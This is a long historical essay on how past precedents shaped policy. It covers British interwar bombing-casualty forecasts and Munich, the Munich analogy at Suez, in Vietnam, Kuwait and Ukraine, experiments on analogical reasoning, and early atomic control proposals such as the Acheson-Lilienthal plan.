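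Titmuss explains how the Air Staff reached that last figure. It expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to carry a combined 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, and more for British defences, bad weather, forced landings and other losses. It also allowed for an opening attack of up to 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, assumed that an attack might last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties a ton, that total implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day:

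600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties a ton = 1,800,000 casualties, a third of them deaths.

Officials planned accordingly. The Ministry of Health estimated it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry sent local authorities a million burial forms.

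Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, as Titmuss records in *Arithmetic of Stress*. The committee had expected ten times as many deaths in two months.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Most of the error in the planners' forecast came from the casualty rate. In 1940–41 a ton of high explosive dropped on a large British city by night killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. If the planners had kept their 36,000 tons and used that death rate, they would have predicted roughly 160,000 dead. The table shows the outcome alongside the earlier samples. The 1917 figure comes from a 1925 newspaper article, *Air Raids on Britain*, which reported 2,208 casualties from 51 tons, and the rest are from Titmuss.

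| Raids in the sample | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1914–18 | 16 |
| Britain, 1917 only | 43 |
| London, sixteen night raids, 1917–18 | 52 |
| London, two day raids | 121 |
| Barcelona, March 1938 | 72 |
| Barcelona, almost the whole civil war | 17 |
| Large British cities, 1940–41 | 15–20 |

The British average for 1914–18 is close to the outcome partly by luck, since it covers villages and open country as well as cities. Barcelona's long-run figure was the better guide because it came from repeated attacks on a modern city.

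Correcting the old data would not have fixed the forecast, since 38 casualties a ton is still about twice the real rate. The more serious mistake was to treat the rate as constant. In the London region in early 1941, it ranged from 2.9 casualties a ton where fewer than five people lived on an acre to about 20 where more than 40 did. An attack on the scale the Air Staff imagined would have driven people out of the city centre within days, so each later ton would have hit fewer people. The sixteen raids of 1917–18 could not have shown this, because none was heavy enough to empty London. The aeroplane and the high-explosive bomb were both familiar by 1937, but the planners were predicting an attack hundreds of times heavier than the ones they had measured.

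The error in the tonnage forecast was less obvious. German forces dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice what the sixty-day forecast implied, but they spread it over years and over many places besides London. Under the 1939 estimates, London might have received close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight, more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war. Even the Germans' highest claim for a single attack on London, 1,184 tons in April 1941, was about a third of the 3,500 tons the Air Staff had thought possible.

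Planners also assumed that Germany would open the war with a "knock-out blow" against London, perhaps without declaring war. Mass raids on the city began only in September 1940, a year into the war. The Air Staff had calculated what Germany might be able to do, and departments then planned as though Germany had decided to do it. British officers may have attributed their own ideas to the enemy, since successive chiefs of the Air Staff believed in strategic bombing. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* cites the historian Donald Watt's related criticism that Churchill wrongly assumed the Germans feared such bombing as much as the British did.

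The prediction that morale would break had the weakest evidence. Titmuss found little in thousands of official papers to support it except instinct. One of the few available facts was that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations one night in February 1918 to escape perhaps half a dozen aircraft. But a calm person would also go underground during an air raid. A government committee concluded in 1924 that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which meant 3–4 million cases in six months on the government's figures. Officials, meanwhile, discussed using 17,000 soldiers to control the expected flight from London.

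The predicted panic did not occur. Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids, and that suicides fell. Workers whose homes were uninhabitable missed about six days of work on average. Some 500,000 fewer people left Greater London during the bombing of 1940–41 than had left around the outbreak of war, so the prospect of bombing seems to have driven out more people than the bombing itself. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona had told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness, which suggested that the psychiatrists were wrong. But the raids did not test their prediction at full scale, and Titmuss allows that the refutation might have been less emphatic if the attack had been as early and as heavy as the planners feared.

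### What radar and shelters changed

Baldwin's claim in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through" was nearly right at the time, because defenders had no reliable way of finding bombers before they arrived. Radar, which locates aircraft by radio echoes, gave them one. By 1940 the RAF had combined it with eight-gun fighters in the "Dowding system", named after the head of Fighter Command. The RAF officer John Alexander argues that the system was less of a sudden innovation than people think, and traces the continuous development of British air defence back through the 1920s to the scheme that protected London in 1917–18. If he is right, the few raids that led Britain to overestimate bombing casualties also helped it start building an effective defence.

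Radar doesn't explain much of the gap in casualties per ton, however. Heavy losses to fighters in daylight led the Germans to switch to night bombing, which caused about a third fewer casualties per ton. But the Air Staff had based its figure of 50 casualties per ton on night raids.

Shelters explain some of the gap, though less than one might expect. In November 1940 about 13% of Londoners slept in public shelters or Underground stations, 27% slept in shelters at home, and the rest stayed in their houses. The Ministry of Home Security studied raids on south London that December and estimated that if everyone near a shelter had used it, deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to one common size of bomb would have halved.

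The biologist J. B. S. Haldane saw the flaw in warnings like Baldwin's. In *ARP*, Haldane (1938) pointed out that no gas mask literally gives complete protection, since a large enough gas bomb bursting in the room would kill the wearer, but that in practice a good mask very nearly does. Similarly, "no power on earth" could protect a man from every bomb, but a trench or a train to the country could greatly improve his chances.

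### How far the forecast shaped Munich

By the last week of September 1938, British towns were preparing for the bombing they feared. Newspapers excerpted in Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 September 1938* reported that schools in Bolton had closed so that staff could fit gas masks there, and that Cardiff was about to dig nine miles of trenches.

*The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), Brett Holman's review on Airminded, summarises a 1980 book by the historian Uri Bialer. Bialer found that cabinet ministers largely shared the public's fear of bombing, that this fear had a "material influence" on both defence and foreign policy, and that the preoccupation went beyond reason. Churchill, who opposed appeasement, later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

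A. J. P. Taylor took the opposite view in 1961. According to Peden, Taylor claimed that Chamberlain acted for the rights of the German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not from military weakness or fear of air attack. Chamberlain's defence of the agreement, in Macmillan's *Seeking a Diplomatic Solution*, gives Taylor some support because it concerns whether the cause was worth a war. But fear of bombing could still have mattered. Chamberlain argued that nobody could force people to accept the prospect of such a war unless the cause was vital, and the worse the prospect looked, the better the cause had to be. A forecast of 600,000 dead would have raised that standard considerably.

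The military advice can be read both ways. On 20 September, Ismay (1938) advised in *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet* that Germany would probably gain on land by taking Czechoslovakia. In the air, he thought Germany might keep its lead in striking power, but Britain could catch up in defence, or at least narrow the gap, if it made the effort. Anyone who took the casualty forecast seriously therefore had a strong reason to prefer delay. But three days later the chiefs of staff were confident of final victory, which they could hardly have been if they had expected a knock-out blow to succeed.

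Believing the forecast did not commit anyone to concession either. Churchill had told the Commons in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive three or four million people out of London, and he still wanted to fight in 1938. Pacifists and militarists both predicted ruined cities, but used the prediction to argue for opposite policies. Governments also tried to limit the weapon, but the Disarmament Conference of 1932–34 failed, partly because a state could convert its airliners into bombers. Britain kept seeking rules for air warfare until 1939, although critics objected that no enemy would spare a target as vulnerable as London.

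Bialer's case is strongest on defence spending. Fear of bombing put the RAF ahead of the army, and the army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on a force for the continent. That helps explain why Britain had so few divisions to send to France in 1938. So even if Taylor was right about Chamberlain's motives, the forecast had already limited Chamberlain's choices.

### What the forecast could justify

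Titmuss partly defends the planners, arguing that they had a duty to consider the worst and could not have known that the attack would come late and be lighter than expected. This is a good defence of shelters, hospital beds and evacuation, which would save lives whether bombs killed 60,000 people or 600,000. The overestimate cost money and caused alarm, but many more people could have died if the planners had ignored the danger.

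Caution is a weaker defence of a decision like Munich, where giving way was dangerous too. Exaggerating the risk from bombing tenfold doesn't make such a decision more cautious, because it may push the government towards the greater danger. Ministers needed a best estimate of the bombing as well as a worst case, and the multiplier gave them only one number.

Even civil defence planners, who were preparing for the worst, had to guess what the worst would be. They expected corpses and hysteria, and they underestimated the damage a ton of bombs would do to houses. For every civilian killed in the raids, about 35 were bombed out of their homes. By June 1941 some 2,250,000 people had been homeless for at least a time, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

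## Suez, Vietnam and Kuwait: the Munich lesson applied to later conflicts

The Air Staff misjudged a new weapon in the 1930s, but leaders after 1945 more often used the 1930s to judge familiar things, such as armies, borders and rulers with claims on a neighbour. Record finds the Munich lesson behind virtually every major American use of force up to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If the lesson doesn't help leaders distinguish one ordinary aggressor from another, it is unlikely to be more useful for a technology nobody has seen before.

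### Eden and Nasser

On 26 July 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain was the company's largest shareholder, and much of Western Europe's oil came through the canal. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 over Chamberlain's appeasement of Mussolini. According to The New Republic, he wrote to President Eisenhower that Nasser was repeating Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland in 1936. In another letter he conceded that Nasser was no Hitler, because he had no warlike people behind him, but thought the parallel with Mussolini was close.

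Eden compared Nasser's seizure of the canal to Hitler's march into the Rhineland, and the other Arab states and their oil to Austria and Czechoslovakia. The analogy implied that if Britain let the first step pass, it would face a stronger enemy at the second. Eden had been foreign secretary in 1936 and had advised against using force over the Rhineland, so he may also have felt he was correcting his own mistake.

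Nasser's nationalization of the canal resembled Hitler's remilitarization of the Rhineland in that each ruler overturned an arrangement on his own territory that other countries relied on. But the Rhineland mattered because Germany could then fortify its western border and turn east with a growing army. Egypt's army could not have conquered the Middle East. Nasser had also offered to compensate the canal company's shareholders, and when most of the foreign pilots left in September, Egypt kept the ships moving without them.

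A politician could accept the Munich analogy and still reject Eden's policy. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, told Parliament that Nasser's conduct was "exactly the same that we encountered from Mussolini and Hitler". But he opposed the invasion because he thought Britain should use force only in keeping with the United Nations Charter.

Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt to give themselves a pretext to seize the canal. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French paratroops landed a week later. Egypt sank ships in the canal and closed it until the following spring. The pound came under pressure, the United States refused to help, and Eden accepted a ceasefire the day after the first landings. He resigned in January 1957, and Egypt kept the canal.

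Nasser did have wider ambitions, as Eden's defenders can point out. He joined Egypt to Syria in 1958 and sent an army to Yemen in 1962. But Syrian leaders had asked for the union, which lasted three years, and the army in Yemen got stuck there. The invasion also led to the closure of the Suez Canal, which it was supposed to keep open. Eden's comparison with the Rhineland crisis left out the United States, which decided the outcome at Suez. Britain could not fight a war in 1956 without American money, and there was no equivalent constraint in the Rhineland crisis.

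### Three precedents for Vietnam

Lyndon Johnson later told the historian Doris Kearns that if he had let Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, run through the streets of Saigon, he would have been doing exactly what Chamberlain did. Record accepts this account and says the analogy indisputably propelled the United States into Vietnam. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained at the time about a habit of "policy-making by analogy". He objected to colleagues who thought talking to the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, would be another Munich (quoted in Lobe 2002).

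Khong compared what officials said about Vietnam in speeches with what they said in meetings and memoranda. He found that they cited the Korean War most in both settings, and that they also cited Munich in both. At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, asked whether the others could not see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich". Officials mentioned the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which ended French rule in Indochina, mainly in private, presumably because they did not want to remind voters of it.

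The Munich lesson was part of the reason the United States fought in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought communism was acting as Hitler and the Japanese had, and sent troops, who drove the invaders back. He then warned General Douglas MacArthur that advancing further might bring China into the war. According to The New Republic, MacArthur replied that stopping would appease the Chinese as Britain had appeased Hitler. He advanced, and a vast Chinese army drove his troops back. Officials in 1965 therefore concluded from Korea that they should resist aggression but avoid provoking China.

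The second lesson matters because Johnson had more than two options. He laid out five for the National Security Council on 27 July 1965. The table extends Khong's argument to all five.

| Option | Reasoning from Munich | Reasoning from Korea | Reasoning from Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Ruled out | Ruled out | Best course |
| Stay at present strength | Too weak | Too weak | Leads to defeat |
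| Send more troops without calling up reserves | Acceptable | Best course | Leads to defeat |
| Call up reserves and go on a war footing | Acceptable | Might bring in China | Leads to defeat |
| Bomb the North with the strategic air force | Acceptable | Likely to bring in China | No clear guidance |

In 1965 Johnson sent more troops to Vietnam without calling up the reserves. The Munich analogy explains why he didn't withdraw, but it would have supported a stronger option at least as well. Khong argues that the Korean War analogy explains both why Johnson fought and why he held back. It also explains his decision that February to bomb North Vietnam gradually instead of hitting it hard at once.

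But Johnson had another reason to avoid calling up the reserves. Congress was passing his social programme, and a call-up would have forced a debate about the war and its cost. This explains his choice between the third and fourth options about as well as the Korean analogy does. It explains less well why he rejected the heaviest bombing, which needed no call-up, so Khong's case is stronger there.

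George Ball, the under secretary of state, attacked the Korean precedent in a memorandum in October 1964. In Korea, he wrote, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate with help from many allies. The South Korean government was stable, its people were willing to fight, and the enemy was an army that had openly crossed a border. South Vietnam's governments kept falling, its people had lived through twenty years of war, and the enemy was an insurgency that the North supported by slow infiltration. In June 1965 Ball argued that France's war in Indochina was the better precedent. The French had lost after seven years, with a quarter of a million experienced soldiers still in the field.

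McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered that France had fought to keep a colony and its public was deeply divided, whereas the United States was defending an independent government and had its public's support. Bundy was right about American opinion in June 1965, but within three years the war had divided the United States as well, which shows that a decision can change the conditions on which a comparison was based.

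Ball had an advantage that people applying a precedent seldom have, because much of his precedent was literally the same as the case at hand. The Americans were going to fight in the same country, against much of the same leadership. The two cases were also structurally similar, because the other side could outlast a foreign army whose government would eventually tire of the war.

Saigon fell in April 1975, and communists also took power in Cambodia and Laos, so Johnson's fear of falling dominoes had some basis. But the rest of Southeast Asia did not turn communist. By early 1979 communist Vietnam had fought both communist Cambodia and China, which is hard to reconcile with the Johnson administration's view of Ho as the front of a single Sino-Soviet advance. The warning from Korea, that China might intervene, has held up better. China sent about 320,000 engineers, anti-aircraft gunners and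 other support troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, so American officials had good reason to fear fighting it again.

### Kuwait, where the lesson came closest

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and declared it annexed within a week. President George H. W. Bush, who had fought in the Second World War, compared Saddam Hussein to the aggressors of the 1930s and said that appeasement did not work. A paper from Historians Against the War, *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War*, argues that the comparison came readily to him partly because earlier presidents had used it throughout the Cold War. That may be so, but the comparison could still have led him to the right policy.

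Iraq's invasion of Kuwait fit the Munich analogy in several ways. Saddam had already shown he would use force to take a neighbour's territory. Letting him keep Kuwait would have given him its oil and left his army on the Saudi border, making it easier for him to take more. Even Record, who thinks the Munich analogy almost always misleads, calls the invasion unacceptable because it broke a basic international rule and challenged American dominance in a vital region. Those reasons would apply even if Saddam had wanted nothing beyond Kuwait.

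The Munich analogy fits Kuwait less well on timing. Chamberlain conceded to prevent an attack, but by August 1990 Iraq had already attacked, which makes Kuwait more like Poland in September 1939. The balance of power also differed. Record judges that Iraq was never a match for what the United States could mobilise against it, and the coalition drove the Iraqi army out in only six weeks.

The war also counts against the claim that firmness prevents war, because hundreds of thousands of troops and a United Nations deadline did not persuade Saddam to leave Kuwait. The case therefore supports refusing to let an aggressor keep what he has seized, if he can be defeated with bearable losses. It does not establish whether Saddam would have gone on to Saudi Arabia.

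Although Bush had compared Saddam to Hitler, he stopped the war once Kuwait was free and left Saddam in power. Advocates of the 2003 invasion revived the analogy. Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, argued that striking Hitler at the time of Munich would have meant an immediate war, but that the later one was much worse. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, told a doubtful colleague, "You are Chamberlain, and I am Churchill." But the conditions that made the lesson reasonable in 1990 were gone. Saddam had not annexed another country this time, twelve years of war and sanctions had broken his military power, and after the invasion American inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Record still thought in 2005 that there was a strong moral and legal case for overthrowing Saddam, but that case was separate from the Munich analogy.

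Kuwait in 1991 is a fairly clear counterexample to The New Republic's claim that every invocation of Munich in more than seventy years has led to disaster.

### How people fill in the roles

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, suggested that it was only a slight exaggeration to say the United States "went to war over an analogy". They tested what people understood by the analogy, not whether it led to the war. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the bombing began, they asked 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and then name the closest Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Bush.

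Forty-one of the students gave no match for Bush, the United States or both. The researchers concentrated on 42 students who knew enough to give a usable set of answers.

| | United States matched with wartime America | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

About 81% of the students matched the leader and the country with the same wartime nation, but they used two incompatible versions of the analogy. Some matched the United States with wartime America, and others matched it with Britain. This choice affected how they matched other countries. Among students who matched the United States with wartime America, half of those who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who matched the United States with Britain, nobody chose Britain for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France.

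In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but each stressing different facts. Among students who gave a clear answer, most of those who read a history centred on Churchill and Britain matched Bush with Churchill and America with Britain. A history centred on Roosevelt and American supplies led students to match Bush with Roosevelt and America with the United States of that war. The other two histories were written to make students match Bush with the leader of one country and America with the other country, but they largely failed. Across all four, 88% of the students who gave clear answers matched Bush and America with a leader and his own country.

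So a speaker can change the mapping without saying anything false. This could matter for policy because Churchill led a country that fought from the start, while Roosevelt supplied other countries for two years and went to war only after Japan attacked. The experiments show how the roles shift, but the researchers did not ask the students what they wanted Bush to do, so it is unclear from this work whether opinions about the war shift too.

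In an earlier experiment that did measure advice, *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. He varied details that had no bearing on what to do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state during Vietnam. Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response.

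The sample of 42 students was small, and a cabinet would have far more information about a real crisis. But Gilovich found a similar effect among people making judgments in their own field. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the Second World War, and so use it to warn against either an uncompromising policy or a conciliatory one. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* reports experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Some participants read that the harsh peace of Versailles had led to the war, and others that the concessions at Munich had. They also read that the United States was being either uncompromising or conciliatory towards Iran. The researchers expected participants to predict a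 worse outcome when the United States seemed to be repeating the mistake they had just read about, and concluded that such lessons do influence predictions.

### Do leaders choose first and find the analogy afterwards?

Leaders have a good reason to cite analogies even when they don't use them to make decisions. In survey experiments by Blair and colleagues, citing a precedent raised approval of a president's strategy. It also raised the share of people who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 percentage points, and favourable views of qualities such as the president's competence and intelligence by 14.2 points. Munich, which the president cited to justify force against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, was the only analogy that significantly increased people's sense of a moral duty to act. The published version of the study, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*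 (2026), adds that appeals to expert advice affect opinion in similar ways.

Sceptics think analogies serve mostly to persuade. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) examined how the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected decisions in Congress over the Gulf. They concluded that ideology and party determined members' choices, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify those choices.

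Diplomacy in the 1950s also supports the sceptics. In 1954 Eisenhower cited the failure to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler when he asked Britain to join military action in Indochina. Churchill, then prime minister, and Eden, his foreign secretary, refused. Two years later Eden invoked the 1930s to seek Eisenhower's support over Suez, also without success. All three men had lived through the 1930s and respected the lesson, but none accepted it when an ally used it to argue for a war he did not want.

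Khong replies that officials also reasoned from analogies in private, where they had no public to win over. This supports his case but doesn't settle it, because officials in a meeting still have colleagues to persuade. His better evidence is that the Korean analogy fits the specific option Johnson chose, whereas a general wish to contain communism would have fitted several. He also uses psychology to explain why officials kept relying on the Korean analogy after Ball had set out its faults. Officials who only needed a justification could have switched to one that was easier to defend.

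The two sides are partly explaining different decisions. Members of Congress voted in January 1991 for or against authorising force, and party loyalty can settle a vote like that. Johnson's advisers had to choose how to fight, and their ideology gave them much less guidance on that. People's existing views probably affect whether they find Munich convincing at all, and a precedent probably has more influence on the form of the policy that follows. Eden, for instance, already had strong reasons to want Nasser gone, but the memory of the 1930s probably made waiting look more dangerous to him than it was.

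### Munich and Ukraine

In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, said there was a "whiff of Munich" in the air. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, argued that the West had already tried appeasing Vladimir Putin, over Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. Two years later, before a vote on military aid, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul, told colleagues to ask themselves whether they were Chamberlain or Churchill. In speeches to foreign audiences, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also evoked events from their own countries' pasts, according to UC Merced's *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025).

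Blair and colleagues note that Putin also used the lesson. On the morning of the invasion of Ukraine, he told Russians that the Soviet Union had tried to appease Germany before 1941 and that Russia would not repeat that mistake. The lesson is to resist aggressors, but people who apply it have to decide for themselves who the aggressor is.

There is plenty of evidence about whether Russia has aims in Ukraine beyond its current demand. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine. It signed two ceasefire agreements, then sent columns towards Kyiv in 2022 and declared four more regions annexed that September. In 2025 it demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region it still held, including a belt of fortified cities. This is structurally similar to the Czechs giving up their border forts under the Munich agreement, because handing over such a position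 makes the next attack easier.

The case against comparing Ukraine with Munich starts with what each country could do militarily. Czechoslovakia gave up its defences without fighting, whereas by 2025 Ukraine had fought for three years and still had a large army in the field. Chamberlain was trying to avoid a war, but anyone negotiating over Ukraine was trying to end one that would go on killing people for as long as the talks failed. Russia had also spent years taking parts of a single region, while Hitler could overrun his neighbours in weeks. The Quincy Institute's *Appeasement Is Underrated* objects more generally that people treat one episode as proof that dictators are unalterably aggressive. That objection is fair as a criticism of the slogan but weaker when applied to Putin, because the case for thinking he has further aims rests on his own record.

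Russia's nuclear weapons are a more serious difficulty. Churchill wanted Britain to be ready to go to war over Czechoslovakia, but most of the Western politicians who cited Munich over Ukraine proposed sending weapons and money, and few wanted to fight Russia. They were probably right to be careful, but they could not learn from 1938 how careful to be, because no British minister then had to consider whether helping the Czechs might start a nuclear war.

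The Strategist recommends asking what new evidence would make an analogy implausible. The Munich analogy could become implausible for Ukraine, for example, if Russia accepted a settlement that let Ukraine keep its fortified line, a strong army and help from its allies, because a government that planned to attack again would have strong reason to refuse those terms.

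## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949: which precedents were tried

The danger of nuclear war, which had no counterpart at Munich, began when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Few people outside the secret Manhattan Project had known the bomb existed. American officials had to decide whether to keep it, ban it, put it under international control or use it to threaten the Soviet Union. Nobody had governed anything like it, but the officials argued from past cases, chiefly the ban on poison gas, the failure of the League of Nations, the bombing of cities and the appeasement of Hitler.

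### Gas, Hitler and the League

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but it let states keep their stocks and provided no inspectors. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China. Yet Britain, Germany and the United States, which all had large stocks, never used it against one another's troops in the Second World War. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck cited the example of gas to argue against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They pointed out that Americans disapproved of using gas even to shorten the war, and might feel the same about the bomb.

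Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, considered the same precedent, gas, in September 1945 and rejected it. If the bomb were only a more devastating weapon, he wrote to President Truman, the country could rely on secrecy, superiority and international caution, as it had with gas. But he thought the bomb was the start of a new control over nature, too dangerous for the old methods. He proposed a direct bargain with Moscow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the terms. The Soviet Union would refrain from building a bomb, and the West would share peaceful atomic technology and promise not to use the bombs it had. Stimson told Truman that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him, an argument close to the spiral model.

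James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, answered with the deterrence model. He doubted the United States could buy Soviet goodwill, and told Truman, "We tried that once with Hitler. There are no returns on appeasement." But it was unclear what the concession would be. Zaidi and Dafoe note that some people at the cabinet meeting on Stimson's memorandum wrongly thought he wanted to give the Russians the bomb itself.

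In March 1946 Churchill, by then out of office, drew on the 1930s in his "iron curtain" speech at Fulton, Missouri. He said the Russians admired nothing so much as strength, and that it would be "wrong and imprudent" to entrust the bomb's secrets to the United Nations while the organization was still new. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, had favored a similar policy weeks earlier without likening Stalin to Hitler. He thought Soviet leaders, unlike Hitler, avoided unnecessary risks and usually drew back when they met resistance. This was a better reason for firmness than Munich supplied, because Hitler had wanted a war, whereas Kennan was describing a rival whom firmness could stop.

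The League of Nations offered two conflicting lessons. It had failed to stop Japan in Manchuria or Italy in Ethiopia, which suggested that a new authority needed power to punish. But the League had also been weak because great powers stayed out or left, and the founders of the United Nations gave the five strongest members a veto largely to keep them in. An atomic authority that could punish a great power would therefore weaken the veto that persuaded great powers to belong.

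International control of a weapon also had a precedent, though it was never put into practice. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes interwar proposals to put air power under international control, which Churchill had supported.

### One more weapon, or an end to winning wars

The bombing of Germany and Japan gave officials far more evidence than the Air Staff had in the 1930s. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done the same physical damage as the single aircraft at Hiroshima. The incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed perhaps 100,000 people, more than died at Nagasaki. On this evidence, the bomb allowed air forces to use far fewer aircraft to cause destruction they could already cause.

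Many soldiers and politicians reasoned like this. The US Army expected atomic bombs to help slow a Soviet advance but not to transform war, while the air force came to see them as a way to deliver a knock-out blow. Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. He had good reason to play down a weapon he did not have, and his programme to build one was already under way.

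Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, argued the opposite in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it must be to avert them. He began with a day in August 1944 when 101 German flying bombs approached London and the defenders shot down all but four. That was an excellent result against ordinary explosives, but four atomic bombs would have destroyed much of the city. Haldane's point about gas masks, that protection can be very useful without being perfect, no longer held when a single failure could kill tens of thousands of people.

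Superiority in numbers also mattered less. If 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck an enemy's economy, Brodie argued, a country with 6,000 would gain little from the extra 4,000. Each side would hold back only if it expected the other to survive an attack and retaliate, so protecting the means of retaliation mattered most.

Brodie used the precedent well because he identified exactly what had changed. In earlier air wars, damage had depended on how many bombers got through, and defenders could win by shooting down a modest share of them in every raid. The Survey's comparison of damage at Hiroshima was accurate but left out this change. Still, Brodie was describing a world in which both sides had the bomb. In 1946 only one did, and he did not explain how to get through the years before the other had it too.

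### Arguing from uranium

The most detailed plan of those years relied much less on precedent. In January 1946 the under secretary of state, Dean Acheson, became chairman of a committee on atomic energy. The committee appointed a board of five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the science and did much of the drafting. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their plan in March.

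Their reasoning began with the fact that large amounts of energy come only from joining very light atomic nuclei or splitting very heavy ones. They thought joining light nuclei, as the sun does, was out of reach. Splitting heavy ones releases a usable amount of energy only in a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus sends out neutrons that split others. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain one. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process, so whoever controlled uranium controlled the bomb.

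A bomb-maker had to get the ore, turn it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rarer form of uranium that a bomb can use), and build the weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any of these three problems, or could with small changes.

| Dangerous, for an international authority only | Safe enough for nations and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
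| Enriching uranium in the isotope 235 | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other atomic research |

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 first considered a system of inspection, but rejected it as the main safeguard. The same reactor can make both electricity and bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want a job looking for cheats, and without them the inspectors would not recognise a new kind of plant.

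So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Violations would be much easier to recognise, because only the authority could lawfully open a uranium mine, and any other uranium mine would be a warning, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs. The United States would give up its advantages in stages and could keep making bombs at first.

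Barnard and colleagues used physics to determine what had to be controlled, but they did use analogies when considering how to staff and supervise the atomic authority. They compared a force of atomic inspectors to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and suggested that the United Nations might oversee the authority roughly as Congress oversees American agencies. This division seems sensible, since an atomic agency would have many of the same problems as other agencies, even though its subject was new.

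Physics settled less than the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) suggested it would. The report's safe power reactors depended on "denaturing", or mixing in another isotope of the same element to make the fuel useless for bombs. The report acknowledged that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort, but even that was too hopeful, and Zaidi and Dafoe say later experience has not borne the idea out. Doubts arose at once. According to the report, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, brought scientists together in April 1946 to review how much safety denaturing provided.

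The hydrogen bomb, which joins light nuclei, also arrived much sooner than the consultants' remarks about the sun suggested. The United States tested one in November 1952. Its early arrival did limited harm to their case, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to ignite it and so still needs uranium or plutonium.

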